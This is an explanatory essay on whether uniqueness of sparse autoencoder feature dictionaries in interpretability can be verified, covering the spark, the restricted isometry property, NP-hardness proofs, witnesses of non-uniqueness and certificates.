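# What Worst-Case Intractability Implies for Verifying Interpretability Feature Dictionaries

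## What is a feature dictionary, and what would it mean to verify that it is unique?

A feature dictionary is a list of directions that researchers use to describe the inner workings of a neural network. When a language model processes text, each layer produces an activation, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The raw numbers mean little to a human reader. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into understandable parts, therefore rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from this long, fixed list. They then try to attach a meaning to every direction, such as Korean text or Albert Einstein.

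Many interpretability researchers hope that there is a single correct dictionary, or list of features. The standard mathematical conditions for uniqueness are NP-hard to check, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that is both fast and correct on every possible dictionary, and few people expect to find one. Whether this makes it impossible to verify that a dictionary we already have is unique depends a good deal on what "unique" and "verify" mean.

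### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is a single coordinate of the activation, and most neurons don't have a single meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One proposed cause is superposition. A space of M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. A network could therefore store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. The slight overlaps between directions cause errors, but these stay small as long as only a few features are active at once. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) formalize this as two assumptions in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary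 Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. First, the activation equals a feature matrix times a vector of feature strengths, which are never negative and mostly zero. Second, the matrix has more columns than rows, every column has length 1, and the inner product of any two columns is at most some small number ε in absolute value. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether models really consist of such features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

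In symbols, the description is

x ≈ Dz

Here x is the activation minus a constant offset. D is the dictionary, a matrix with M rows and N columns, where N is larger than M. Each column is an *atom*, which is what people label as a feature. The vector z is the *sparse code*. It has N entries, one per atom, and at most k of them are nonzero. The positions of the nonzero entries form its *support*, the set of atoms in use. So Dz is a weighted sum of at most k atoms, such as some amount of atom 12 plus some amount of atom 3,071.

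To find D, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two parts. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix and sets most of the results to zero, which gives z. The decoder multiplies z by D. Training adjusts both parts so that Dz comes close to x over a very large number of activations (8 billion in the work of Bricken and colleagues). The trained decoder matrix is the dictionary. SAEs differ mainly in how they force the zeros. Some add a penalty on the size of the coefficients, while a TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero.

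In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The activations have M = 768 dimensions, the dictionary has N = 4,096 atoms, and each input may use k = 40 of them. Given x and D, finding z means solving 768 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Such a system ordinarily has infinitely many solutions, but limiting z to 40 nonzero entries might reduce them to one.

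### What people want from a canonical dictionary

The strongest version of the hope is that a dictionary's features are *canonical*. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a set of features that is unique, meaning no rival set exists; complete, meaning it leaves out no necessary feature; and atomic, meaning none of its features breaks down into smaller ones.

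Uniqueness matters for fairly practical reasons. Someone has to work out what 4,096 atoms mean, and has to start again if a second training run produces different atoms. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list this repeated work among their arguments for consistent features, along with the reproducibility of published findings and the trust that outsiders can place in explanations drawn from private data. They also point out that steering a model or removing knowledge from it through a feature assumes that the feature is well defined. Bricken and colleagues had similar uses in mind, such as monitoring a network for the activation of a particular feature. In practice, features can vary considerably between runs. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features recurred across random seeds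 in one large autoencoder.

Leask and colleagues doubt that autoencoders find a canonical set of features, and their evidence bears mostly on completeness and atomicity. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some of them improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the atoms of a first one, and it split the atom for "Einstein" into pieces such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

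A toy case in the same paper shows why that happens. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six atoms can cover every coloured shape with two active atoms ("blue" and "square"). A dictionary of nine atoms can cover each combination with one active atom ("blue square"). Training for sparsity favours the nine, although the six look more fundamental. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

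Uniqueness is the part of the definition where the hardness results apply, and it covers two properties that are easy to confuse. *Code uniqueness* concerns a fixed dictionary: no activation has two different k-sparse codes in it. *Dictionary uniqueness* concerns the data: only one dictionary explains them with k-sparse codes, apart from changes in the order and scale of its atoms. (Swapping atoms 17 and 203, or doubling an atom and halving its coefficients, alters nothing of substance.)

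### Code uniqueness and the spark

For a fixed dictionary, codes with k active atoms are unique exactly when the dictionary's *spark* is greater than 2k. A set of columns is linearly dependent if some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, sums to the zero vector. The spark is the size of the smallest such set. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) gives a short proof of essentially this result.

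Suppose first that two different codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activation. Then Dz = Dz′, so D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ is not zero and has at most 2k nonzero entries, the columns of D at those entries are linearly dependent, and the spark is at most 2k.

Now suppose the spark is at most 2k. Then some nonzero vector v with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies Dv = 0. Split those entries into two groups of at most k each. Let z hold the first group, and let z′ hold the second group with the signs reversed. Then v = z − z′, so Dz = Dz′, and the same activation has two different codes.

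A dictionary of four atoms in three dimensions illustrates this. The first three atoms are the coordinate directions e₁, labelled "red", e₂, labelled "square", and e₃, which represents an unrelated feature. The fourth, labelled "red square", is (e₁ + e₂)/√2, the normalised sum of e₁ and e₂. No two atoms are parallel, so the spark is more than 2. But "red" plus "square" minus √2 times "red square" is zero, so these three atoms are linearly dependent and the spark is 3.

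With k = 1, the condition holds because 3 > 2, so no activation has two one-atom codes. With k = 2, it fails because 3 < 4. The activation e₁ + e₂ can then be coded as one unit of "red" and one of "square", or as √2 units of "red square". Preferring the code with fewer atoms settles this case, but not every case. The activation 2e₁ + e₂ can be coded as two units of "red" and one of "square", or as one unit of "red" and √2 units of "red square". Both codes use exactly two atoms, and there is no geometric reason to prefer either. A user of an SAE would not notice the ambiguity, because the encoder returns a single code for every activation whether or not others exist.

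These collisions come from the vector (1, 1, 0, −√2). It is a *witness of non-uniqueness*, meaning a nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries that D maps to zero.

Nelson and colleagues point out that the usual SAE encoders allow only coefficients that are zero or positive, whereas the classical theory allows both signs. With this restriction, a spark above 2k still guarantees unique codes, but it is not necessary. For instance, a dictionary that contains an atom and its exact opposite has a spark of 2, so it fails the test even at k = 1, although nonnegative one-atom codes always distinguish the two. The red-square collision still occurs under the restriction, since all the coefficients in its codes are positive.

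For the dictionary with 768 dimensions, the spark is between 2 and 769, because any 769 vectors in a 768-dimensional space are linearly dependent. Two supports of 40 atoms cover at most 80 atoms, so codes are unique if and only if every set of s = 2k = 80 atoms is linearly independent.

The spark differs from the rank, which is the *largest* number of independent columns and which a computer can find quickly. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives a small matrix with rank 4 and spark 3. To show by brute force that the spark is greater than 80, one has to rule out a dependence in every set of 80 columns, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ such sets.

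### Uniqueness with noise

A small change to one atom can remove an exact dependence but leave two codes with nearly the same activation. If we add a fourth dimension, e₄, to the toy example and tilt "red square" slightly into it, so that the atom points along e₁ + e₂ + 0.01e₄, all four atoms become independent. The spark condition then holds, and no two codes give the same activation. But the activation from one unit of "red" plus one of "square" is still only 0.01 away from the activation from √2 units of "red square".

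An SAE never reconstructs activations that precisely. The standard TopK autoencoder of Nelson and colleagues has a mean squared error of 0.166 on Pythia activations scaled to length 1, or a typical error of about 0.4. A gap of 0.01 is useless when the error is that large.

The *restricted isometry property*, or RIP, is the version of the condition that tolerates noise. A dictionary has it at sparsity s, with constant δ below 1, if

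(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every vector z with at most s nonzero entries, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. Multiplying by D must neither shrink nor stretch such a vector by much. The left-hand inequality does the work for uniqueness. Apply it with s = 2k to the difference of two k-sparse codes, and it follows that different codes produce activations a definite distance apart. In particular D sends no such difference to zero, so the RIP at 2k implies a spark above 2k.

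TheGIVEN constant δ also limits how much the codes can differ when reconstruction is inexact. If two k-sparse codes both reproduce an activation to within ε, their images under D are at most 2ε apart, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ), or about 2.8ε when δ = 0.5. In the tilted example at k = 2, the vector (1, 1, 0, −√2) has length 2 and an image of length 0.01, so δ is at least 0.999975 and the bound is at least 400ε. The dictionary therefore passes the exact test but is useless in practice. For real activations, what matters is how small δ is, and any sparse vector that D sends *nearly* to zero is a witness of non-uniqueness.

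### Dictionary uniqueness

So far, D was given. If only the activations are given, unique codes do not guarantee a unique dictionary. In the coloured-shapes example, if every picture has one colour and one shape at fixed strengths, the six-atom and nine-atom dictionaries both explain the data perfectly, and each has unique codes at its own level of sparsity. That comparison changes N and k, which the strict definition of dictionary uniqueness holds fixed, but uniqueness can also fail when N and k stay the same. If "red" and "square" always occur together in the data, in varying amounts, the activations determine only the plane that the two atoms span, and many other pairs of directions in that plane would fit equally well.

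So dictionary uniqueness requires varied data as well as a good matrix. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from the dictionary-learning literature that makes this precise. For any k, there is a particular collection of k-sparse codes such that, if activations are built from them, any two dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and explain all of these activations with k-sparse codes must agree up to order and scale. The collection contains k times the square of the number of possible supports, which is about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ codes for 4,096 atoms and k = 40. By comparison, Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens of text. The theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, and much less may be enough under other assumptions, but it does not by itself show that a dictionary learned from a real dataset is unique. It also assumes the spark condition, so the difficulty of checking that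 condition remains.

Fixing the dictionary also does not guarantee unique codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder that uses all the atoms has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but picks different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs. Two laboratories could agree on every atom in such a dictionary and still disagree about which features were active.

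### What "hard to check" means

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions by how quickly the work of answering them grows with the size of the input. *P* is the class of questions that some algorithm answers quickly, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. *NP* is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof, called a *witness*, that a computer can check quickly. For example, a completed sudoku grid is a witness that the puzzle has a solution, and it is quick to check even though filling it in may have taken a long time.

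The question "Does this dictionary have a spark of at most 80?" is in NP because a "yes" has a witness, a set of at most 80 dependent atoms, that can be checked with routine linear algebra. The opposite question, "Is the spark greater than 80?", is in *coNP*, the class in which every "no" has a short proof. To verify code uniqueness, one must show that the answer to this second question is "yes".

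A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different classes. If they are, no NP-hard problem has an algorithm that is fast and correct on all inputs. The question dates from 1971. The Chinese news article *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (新智元, 2026) described it as still open in November 2026, after AI systems had settled several other famous problems.

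In practice, verification can aim for a *certificate*, the output of a check that may return no answer but never approves a dictionary that lacks the property. This is a more modest aim than an algorithm that answers correctly every time. Suppose a fast method proves that the spark of the 4,096-atom dictionary is at least 50. That guarantees unique codes for up to 24 active atoms but leaves the case of 40 undecided. A proof that the spark is at least 81 would settle that case, even if the same method performed badly on other dictionaries.

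## What has been proved hard, and what does it rule out?

Verifying by brute force that codes are unique in the 4,096-atom dictionary would require checking all of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 atoms. Each check takes only about ten million arithmetic operations, but a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need about 10¹⁵¹ years to check every set.

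This rules out brute force, but a faster method might exist. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) make this point about the RIP in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*. Finding the rank of a matrix also looks like it requires a huge search, but Gaussian elimination does it quickly.

Even the spark is easy to compute for some matrices. One example is a matrix built from a graph, which is a set of vertices with edges between some pairs of them. The matrix has one row per vertex and one column per edge, and each column has a 1 in the row for one end of its edge, a −1 in the row for the other end and zeros elsewhere. A set of these columns is dependent exactly when their edges contain a cycle, so the spark is the length of the shortest cycle, which a computer can find quickly. Showing that the spark is hard to compute in general therefore requires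 a proof.

### How a graph becomes a dictionary

For years researchers said that computing the spark is NP-hard, mostly without giving a proof or a reference. Tillmann and Pfetsch found that Leonid Khachiyan had proved a special case in 1995, that it is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) to decide whether a matrix with M rows has M columns that are linearly dependent. For activations of 768 dimensions, this result covers sets of 768 atoms but not sets of 80. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that, given a matrix with rational entries and any positive integer s, it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of at most s columns is linearly dependent. Computing the spark is therefore NP-hard, because anyone who knew the spark could answer this question by comparing it with s.

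The proof is a *reduction*, a procedure that turns every instance of a problem already known to be hard into an instance of the new problem, so a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one. Here the old problem is to decide whether a graph contains a *clique* of a given size q, meaning a set of q vertices with an edge between every pair. In a social network, a clique of five is five people who all know one another.

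Suppose we are looking for a clique of five vertices, which has ten edges. The reduction builds a matrix with one column for each edge of the graph. The top part of the matrix has one row per vertex, and each column has a 1 in the rows for its edge's two endpoints. Four extra rows below contain powers of very large numbers, chosen to prevent accidental linear dependencies between these rows and the vertex rows.

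The ten edges of a clique of five touch only five vertices, so their ten columns have nonzero entries in just nine rows, one for each vertex plus the four extra rows. Ten vectors in a nine-dimensional space are always dependent, so a clique of five makes the spark at most 10. Ten edges that do *not* form a clique touch at least six vertices, so their columns have nonzero entries in at least ten rows, and the extra rows ensure that the columns are independent. Tillmann and Pfetsch also show that no set of fewer than ten columns is dependent, whatever the graph. The spark is therefore at most 10 exactly when the graph has a clique of five, and any witness of non-uniqueness in this dictionary corresponds to such a clique. The same construction works for larger cliques of size q, with q(q − 1)/2 − q − 1 extra rows.

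At the size of the running example, this recipe can encode the question of whether a graph with 704 vertices and 4,096 edges contains a clique of 13. Such a clique has 78 edges, which corresponds to k = 39 active atoms. The recipe then needs 64 extra rows, which leaves 704 of the 768 rows for vertices. Existing clique algorithms can solve a problem this small. The largest entry in the matrix would have more than six billion digits, while an SAE weight typically has about seven.

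The matrices in this proof look nothing like trained dictionaries, and at 768 by 4,096 they aren't hard to check. The theorem describes how the work of checking grows as graphs and cliques get larger without limit. Other matrices of this size may be very hard to check, but the theorem does not identify any.

### The version with noise

The RIP requires a margin, not just independence, and checking it is also NP-hard. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) proved this in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, and Tillmann and Pfetsch proved it independently. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always decide whether a given matrix has the RIP at a given sparsity s with a given constant δ between 0 and 1.

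The argument relates the RIP to the spark. It starts with a matrix of whole numbers and scales it down until it stretches no vector, which guarantees the right-hand inequality of the RIP. If some s columns are dependent, the left-hand inequality fails for every δ below 1. If no s columns are dependent, then before scaling, the table of inner products of any s columns has a positive whole-number determinant, which is therefore at least 1. This limits how close the columns can be to dependent. Bandeira and colleagues calculate that limit and choose a δ below 1 just large enough for the left-hand inequality to hold. With that δ, the RIP holds exactly when the spark exceeds s.

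The theorem's limitation is its value of δ, which differs from 1 by 2^(−5MN·p), where p bounds the number of bits in each entry. For 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, 5MN alone is about 15.7 million. Two codes that both reproduce an activation to within ε can differ by up to 2ε/√(1 − δ). With this δ, that bound is ε times a number with more than two million digits. The theorem is correct, but the property it covers is too weak to be worth certifying. It would be more useful to know whether the RIP holds with something like δ = 0.5.

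Weed (2018), in *Approximately Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, closed this gap, and also dealt with borderline cases. A practical verifier does not need to separate a dictionary that just passes from one that just fails. It would be enough to tell good dictionaries from clearly bad ones. Weed proved that even this is NP-hard. For every δ between 0 and 1 there are constants λ₁ and λ₂, both greater than 1, such that no fast method (unless P = NP) can always tell apart

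- matrices that have the RIP at sparsity s with constant δ, and
- matrices that lack it even at the lower sparsity s/λ₁ and with the looser constant λ₂δ.

The method may give any answer on matrices that fall in between. So no fast method can always estimate the largest workable s, or the smallest workable δ, to within certain constant factors.

Weed's proof starts from a logic puzzle made of clauses with up to three true-or-false variables each. A clause is satisfied when exactly one of its variables is true. It is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some assignment satisfies every clause from puzzles in which every assignment leaves at least a fixed fraction of the clauses unsatisfied. Weed builds a matrix for which the sparse vectors that shrink the most correspond to assignments, and each unsatisfied clause makes the resulting vector slightly longer. If a puzzle has a perfect solution, the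 matrix therefore shrinks some sparse vector noticeably more than it could shrink any sparse vector in the other case.

The entries of this matrix are fractions whose size does not grow with the matrix, so the hardness is not an artefact of extremely long numbers. This makes the result the most relevant of the hardness theorems for anyone concerned with noise. However, the constants λ₁ and λ₂ may be only slightly above 1, so the theorem does not rule out a fast method that always estimates s to within a factor of ten. Like the other theorems, it also concerns only worst-case matrices.

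### Learning the best dictionary

Two further results concern finding a dictionary rather than checking one. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proves that it is NP-hard to choose a dictionary and codes that reproduce a set of training vectors exactly with as few nonzero coefficients as possible, even when the dictionary has only as many atoms as there are dimensions. Under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a number of nonzeros within even a large factor of the minimum.

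SAEs minimise a squared error instead of requiring an exact fit. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) proves that finding the dictionary with the smallest squared error, or one within a small tolerance of it, is NP-hard even with two atoms and one active atom per sample.

These theorems explain why nobody can promise that training will find the best dictionary, but they don't show that a dictionary is hard to verify once we have it. In the cases the two proofs use, it is trivial to check that codes are unique. One proof uses two atoms with one active at a time, so codes are unique as long as the atoms are not parallel. Tillmann's proof uses as many atoms as dimensions, and its training data force the atoms to be linearly independent, so every vector has exactly one code. The theorems would matter more if "canonical"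 meant the sparsest dictionary that fits the data, since a verifier would then have to show that no sparser one exists.

### From "NP-hard" to "can never be verified"

The pessimistic argument about canonical dictionaries runs as follows.

1. A canonical dictionary must be unique.
2. Uniqueness is a spark or RIP condition.
3. Deciding whether that condition holds is NP-hard.
4. So no efficient verifier exists.
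5. So a canonical dictionary cannot be verified.

Step 1 is true by definition if we use the word as Leask and colleagues do. But it does not specify which kind of uniqueness it means, and step 2 depends on that. The spark condition guarantees unique codes, though it is stronger than most SAEs need. Whether the dictionary is unique also depends on the data.

Step 2 also assumes that codes must be unique for every possible combination of 40 atoms, but many of these combinations may never occur. If the atoms for Korean text and for English legal citations are never active together, it may not matter much that some code containing both is not unique. A weaker condition would require uniqueness only for the combinations a model uses, and checking it is not necessarily hard just because computing the spark is.

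Step 3 is a theorem about methods that must answer correctly for any matrix of any size and any s. If s stays at 80 while dictionaries grow, the number of sets to check grows roughly as N⁸⁰. That is a fixed power of N, so brute force counts as a fast algorithm by the textbook definition. Razaviyayn and colleagues make the same point about the related problem of finding a sparse code, which stops being NP-hard once the sparsity is fixed. NP-hardness is therefore a poor guide to whether one particular check is feasible, because a problem that isn't NP-hard can still take 10¹⁵¹ years to solve, and an NP-hard problem can have many instances that take a second.

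Step 4 requires P ≠ NP. That is still unproved, as is the stronger statement that NP and coNP differ, but few researchers expect the argument to fail here. The problem is the word "verifier". Given P ≠ NP, the theorems rule out a fast method that gives the right answer on *every* matrix, but they leave room for a certificate, which may abstain. Bandeira and colleagues qualify their own theorem by noting that the RIP of some matrices is easy to verify, for instance through the angles between pairs of atoms when s is small.

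The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 5, where it moves from all dictionaries to a single one. The spark of one fixed matrix is a single number, and hardness theory doesn't apply to the difficulty of establishing one number. Uniqueness is easy to prove for some dictionaries. One example has 4,096 atoms, each made of the powers 1, t, t², and so on up to t⁷⁶⁷ of a different number t. These atoms form a Vandermonde matrix, the same kind that the extra rows in the clique reduction rely on. By a standard result, any 768 of the atoms are independent. The spark is therefore 769, the largest possible value, and verifying it only requires checking that the 4,096 numbers are different. This would make a terrible feature dictionary, because many of its atoms are almost parallel and a little noise would ruin the codes, but it has the same shape as the running example and its codes are provably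 unique.

A learned dictionary has no such simple formula, and perhaps nobody can find a proof for it. That failure would be due to the dictionary and the available methods, and would not follow from NP-hardness.

### How SAE papers use the hardness results

Few papers on SAEs go as far as step 5. Papers commonly mention that the spark is intractable and then turn to something else. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach et al., 2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard and that practitioners therefore often use mutual coherence (the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms) and the RIP instead. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) calls the spark "typically intractable to compute" in a footnote and bases its discussion on the RIP.

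Coherence is quick to compute, but deciding whether a matrix has the RIP is NP-hard, just as computing the spark is. The RIP is preferable in theory because it tolerates noise and because random matrices of suitable shape have it with high probability. But a trained dictionary is not a random matrix, so it cannot be assumed to have the RIP. Nelson and colleagues describe the RIP as combinatorially difficult to verify and replace it with a measurable condition on the combinations of atoms that appear in the data. In doing so, they reject step 2 of the argument above.

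Song and colleagues approach the spark condition through what they call the round-trip property, which holds when the encoder returns the same k-sparse code that an activation was built from. If this is true for every k-sparse code, two different codes can never produce the same activation, since the encoder would have to return both. They argue that training a TopK autoencoder encourages this property, which gives a reason to hope that the spark condition holds. Proving it this way would require establishing the property for every possible code, and for 4,096 atoms that again means an enormous number of combinations.

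Squires and Ravikumar (2026) reject the pessimistic argument most directly, in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. They recommend checking the spark of the decoder after training. In the same passage, they acknowledge that computing it exactly is NP-hard, but point out that there are tractable lower bounds, which are all a certificate needs. They add that, given a suitable distribution of codes, a successful check would establish only that the model is unique among models that satisfy the spark condition. A rival dictionary that violates the condition could still explain the same data.

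*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise says that one has to check that a trained network has the required property before applying a recovery guarantee to it. The paper also warns against reading too much into the failure of one method, since guarantees based on coherence hold only when fairly few features are active, but stronger properties such as the RIP can cover more.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) comes closest to the strong inference. In its design, each atom has only d nonzero coordinates, in positions fixed before training. A theorem guarantees that codes are unique if every set of 2k atoms spreads over enough different coordinates and no atom concentrates its weight on too few of them. Mendoza-Smith observes that certifying this kind of spreading, or the RIP, is NP-hard, and therefore offers the theorem as motivation for the design, not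 as a certificate for the trained models. This position is modest and reasonable. It explains why the paper does not certify its own dictionaries, but it is not a claim that nobody could.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes rule out the theorem, so hardness is not always the obstacle. The main experiments in that paper use 512 dimensions and k = 64, so the theorem concerns sets of 128 atoms. If each atom has d nonzero coordinates, the theorem requires every such set to cover more than half of the 128d coordinates it would cover without overlap, or more than 64d. Only 512 coordinates exist, so d must be less than 8. The theorem therefore cannot apply to any autoencoder in this setting with eight or more nonzero coordinates per atom. Codes may still be unique in such a dictionary, but a proof would have to use a different condition.

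## Why is non-uniqueness easy to check and uniqueness hard to prove?

A single nonzero vector v with at most 80 nonzero entries and Dv = 0 is enough to prove that codes in the 4,096-atom dictionary are not unique. To check such a vector, we count its nonzero entries and compute Dv. Each of the 768 coordinates of Dv is a sum of at most 80 products, so the check takes at most 768 × 80 = 61,440 multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Splitting the nonzero entries into two groups of at most 40 gives two codes for the same activation, as in the red-square example.

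Someone who claims that codes *are* unique has no comparable evidence to offer. The obvious proof requires checking all 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 atoms. A particular dictionary might have a shorter proof, but there is good reason to doubt that every dictionary with unique codes has one.

### What counts as a witness

A witness has to be short as well as easy to check. A list of dependent atoms would be enough, but including the coefficients saves the verifier from computing them, and their length is always manageable. If the dictionary's weights have seven digits, a standard formula based on determinants gives whole-number coefficients of at most about 630 digits each, so the whole witness fits in roughly 50,000 digits.

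The verifier needs exact arithmetic to confirm that Dv is exactly zero. Tillmann and Pfetsch prove a lower bound on how short Dv can be when no exact dependence exists. For seven-digit weights and sets of 80 atoms, the bound is only about 10⁻⁷⁴⁹ times the length of v, so a result that rounds to zero on ordinary hardware does not establish anything about the spark.

When coefficients can't be negative, as in most SAEs, a witness must also have at most k positive entries and at most k negative ones. The positive entries then form one code, and the negative entries, with their signs reversed, form the other. In the running example, the limit is 40 of each, and counting them takes the verifier negligible computation.

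### Witnesses when reconstruction is inexact

A vector that D sends *nearly* to zero also makes the code non-unique in practice. Suppose v is the difference between two codes z and z′, and Dv has length 2ε. The activation halfway between Dz and Dz′ is then at distance ε from both, so each code reproduces it with an error of ε. If the SAE's usual error is at least that large, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one code over the other. The check takes the same 61,440 multiplications, plus a few hundred more to compute the lengths of v and Dv.

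The test must also account for the length of v, because halving v halves Dv, so any vector would pass if we shrank it enough. Even if all the atoms were at right angles, two codes at a distance of 2ε could both reproduce some activation to within ε. A near-witness is therefore evidence of a problem with the dictionary only if v is much longer than Dv. With the typical error of 0.4 on Pythia activations, two codes would have to differ by well over 0.8 before we could attribute the difference to the dictionary rather than to poor reconstruction. In the tilted red-square example, v is 200 times as long as Dv, so the ambiguity clearly comes from the dictionary.

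Tillmann and Pfetsch left open whether a matrix that fails the RIP at a given δ always has a short witness of its failure. The set of atoms on which it fails seems to be such a witness. A verifier can compute the 80-by-80 table of their inner products and use exact elimination to decide whether some combination of them shrinks or stretches by more than δ allows.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

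Collisions are also why a fixed dictionary doesn't guarantee unique codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary with many collisions.

For k = 40, the first 40 atoms in the construction lie along the coordinate directions e₁ to e₄₀. Atoms 41 and 42 lie in the plane of e₃₉ and e₄₀, for instance along e₃₉ + ½e₄₀ and ½e₃₉ + e₄₀. The other 4,054 atoms can be any unit vectors in the span of e₁ to e₄₀, so the whole dictionary lies in a 40-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space.

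Atoms 1 to 40 are enough to reach every point of this slice, and so are atoms 1 to 38 together with 41 and 42. Any encoder's reconstruction of an input lies in the slice, so we can write it exactly with either set of 40 atoms. Doing this for every input gives two new encoders with the same error as the original, because they produce the same reconstructions.

If u contains some e₃₉ or e₄₀, one new encoder must use atom 39 or 40 and the other must use atom 41 or 42. For example, one could represent e₃₉ + e₄₀ as one unit each of atoms 39 and 40, and the other could represent it as about 0.75 units each of atoms 41 and 42. The original encoder can't match both, so at least one new encoder is a rival that uses different atoms.

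The main theorem assumes a continuous encoder, so small changes to an input cause only small changes to its code. Continuity extends the disagreement from one input to all the inputs close to it, which together have positive probability. A TopK encoder isn't continuous, because a coefficient drops suddenly to zero when another overtakes it, but rewriting u also works for it. Nelson and colleagues also verified the construction in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean version proves disagreement on at least one input but leaves out the probabilities.

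This result has some limits. The rival may need negative coefficients (writing e₃₉ alone with atoms 41 and 42 takes about 1.49 of one and −0.75 of the other), which a standard TopK encoder doesn't allow. The rival also need not have the simple form of an SAE encoder, so training might never produce it. The dictionary is also extreme, since atoms 39, 40 and 41 lie in one plane, so three atoms are enough for a witness, and no useful SAE would confine all its atoms to 40 dimensions.

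But the construction is this extreme only because it has to work against *every* encoder. A single collision among atoms that a particular encoder uses together is enough to cast doubt on that encoder.

### Why uniqueness may have no short proof

Deciding whether the spark is greater than 2k is *coNP-complete*, meaning that it is in coNP and at least as hard as every other problem in that class. This follows from the clique reduction, because deciding whether the spark is at most 2k is NP-complete. Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that it is also coNP-complete to decide whether a matrix has the RIP at a given sparsity with some δ below 1, and to decide whether its spark has the largest possible value, which is 769 in the running example.

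Suppose every dictionary with a spark above 2k had a short proof of this that a computer could check quickly. The reduction turns any graph with no clique of a given size into a dictionary whose spark is above the corresponding threshold, so a short proof about the dictionary would also be a short proof that the graph has no such clique. Every problem in NP can be translated into a clique problem, so every "no" answer to an NP problem would have a short proof too, including the answer that a large sudoku grid has no solution. NP and coNP would then be the same class, which few researchers believe.

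The claim that NP and coNP differ is stronger than the claim that P and NP differ. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could answer both questions about the spark, and a record of its run would serve as the proof. But NP could equal coNP even if P and NP differed. Every dictionary with unique codes would then have a short proof of uniqueness, though we might not know how to find it.

Tillmann and Pfetsch use "NP-hard" for both kinds of question, since a fast algorithm for one would also answer the other. The distinction matters more to a company that wants to convince an outside auditor. If short proofs exist, the company could spend a year looking for one that the auditor could check in an hour.

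In late November 2026, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Aaronson had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow algorithms for NP-complete problems must be, then raised it to 96% when the two companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The hardness theorems for the spark don't rely on the refuted hypothesis. NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP, so anyone who accepts Aaronson's estimate should give NP ≠ coNP a probability of at most 96%.

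Even if NP and coNP differ, it follows only that every proof system lacks short proofs of uniqueness for some dictionaries with unique codes. Others, such as the Vandermonde dictionary, have a very short proof.

### Finding a witness, or ruling one out

A witness is easy to check, but finding one is, in the worst case, about as hard as deciding whether one exists. If a fast method always found a witness when there was one, we could also use it to decide whether one exists, because finding none within its guaranteed running time would mean there was none.

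Conversely, a fast yes-or-no test for whether the spark is at most 80 would let us quickly find a dependent set of at most 80 atoms whenever one exists. If the test returned "yes" for the full dictionary, we could remove each atom in turn and test again, leaving the atom out if the result was still "yes" and putting it back otherwise. After at most 4,096 rounds, only the atoms of a single dependent set would remain.

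An exact solver must both find a small dependent set and prove that no smaller one exists. Tillmann published such a solver in 2019. It looks for a vector x with Dx = 0 and as few nonzero entries as possible, fixing one entry at 1 to exclude the zero vector. Fast heuristics look for dependent sets, and each one they find is a witness that gives an upper bound on the spark. The solver also rules out whole families of candidate sets at once, which raises a lower bound. When the two bounds meet, the solver has computed the spark, and its run amounts to a proof that no smaller dependent set exists.

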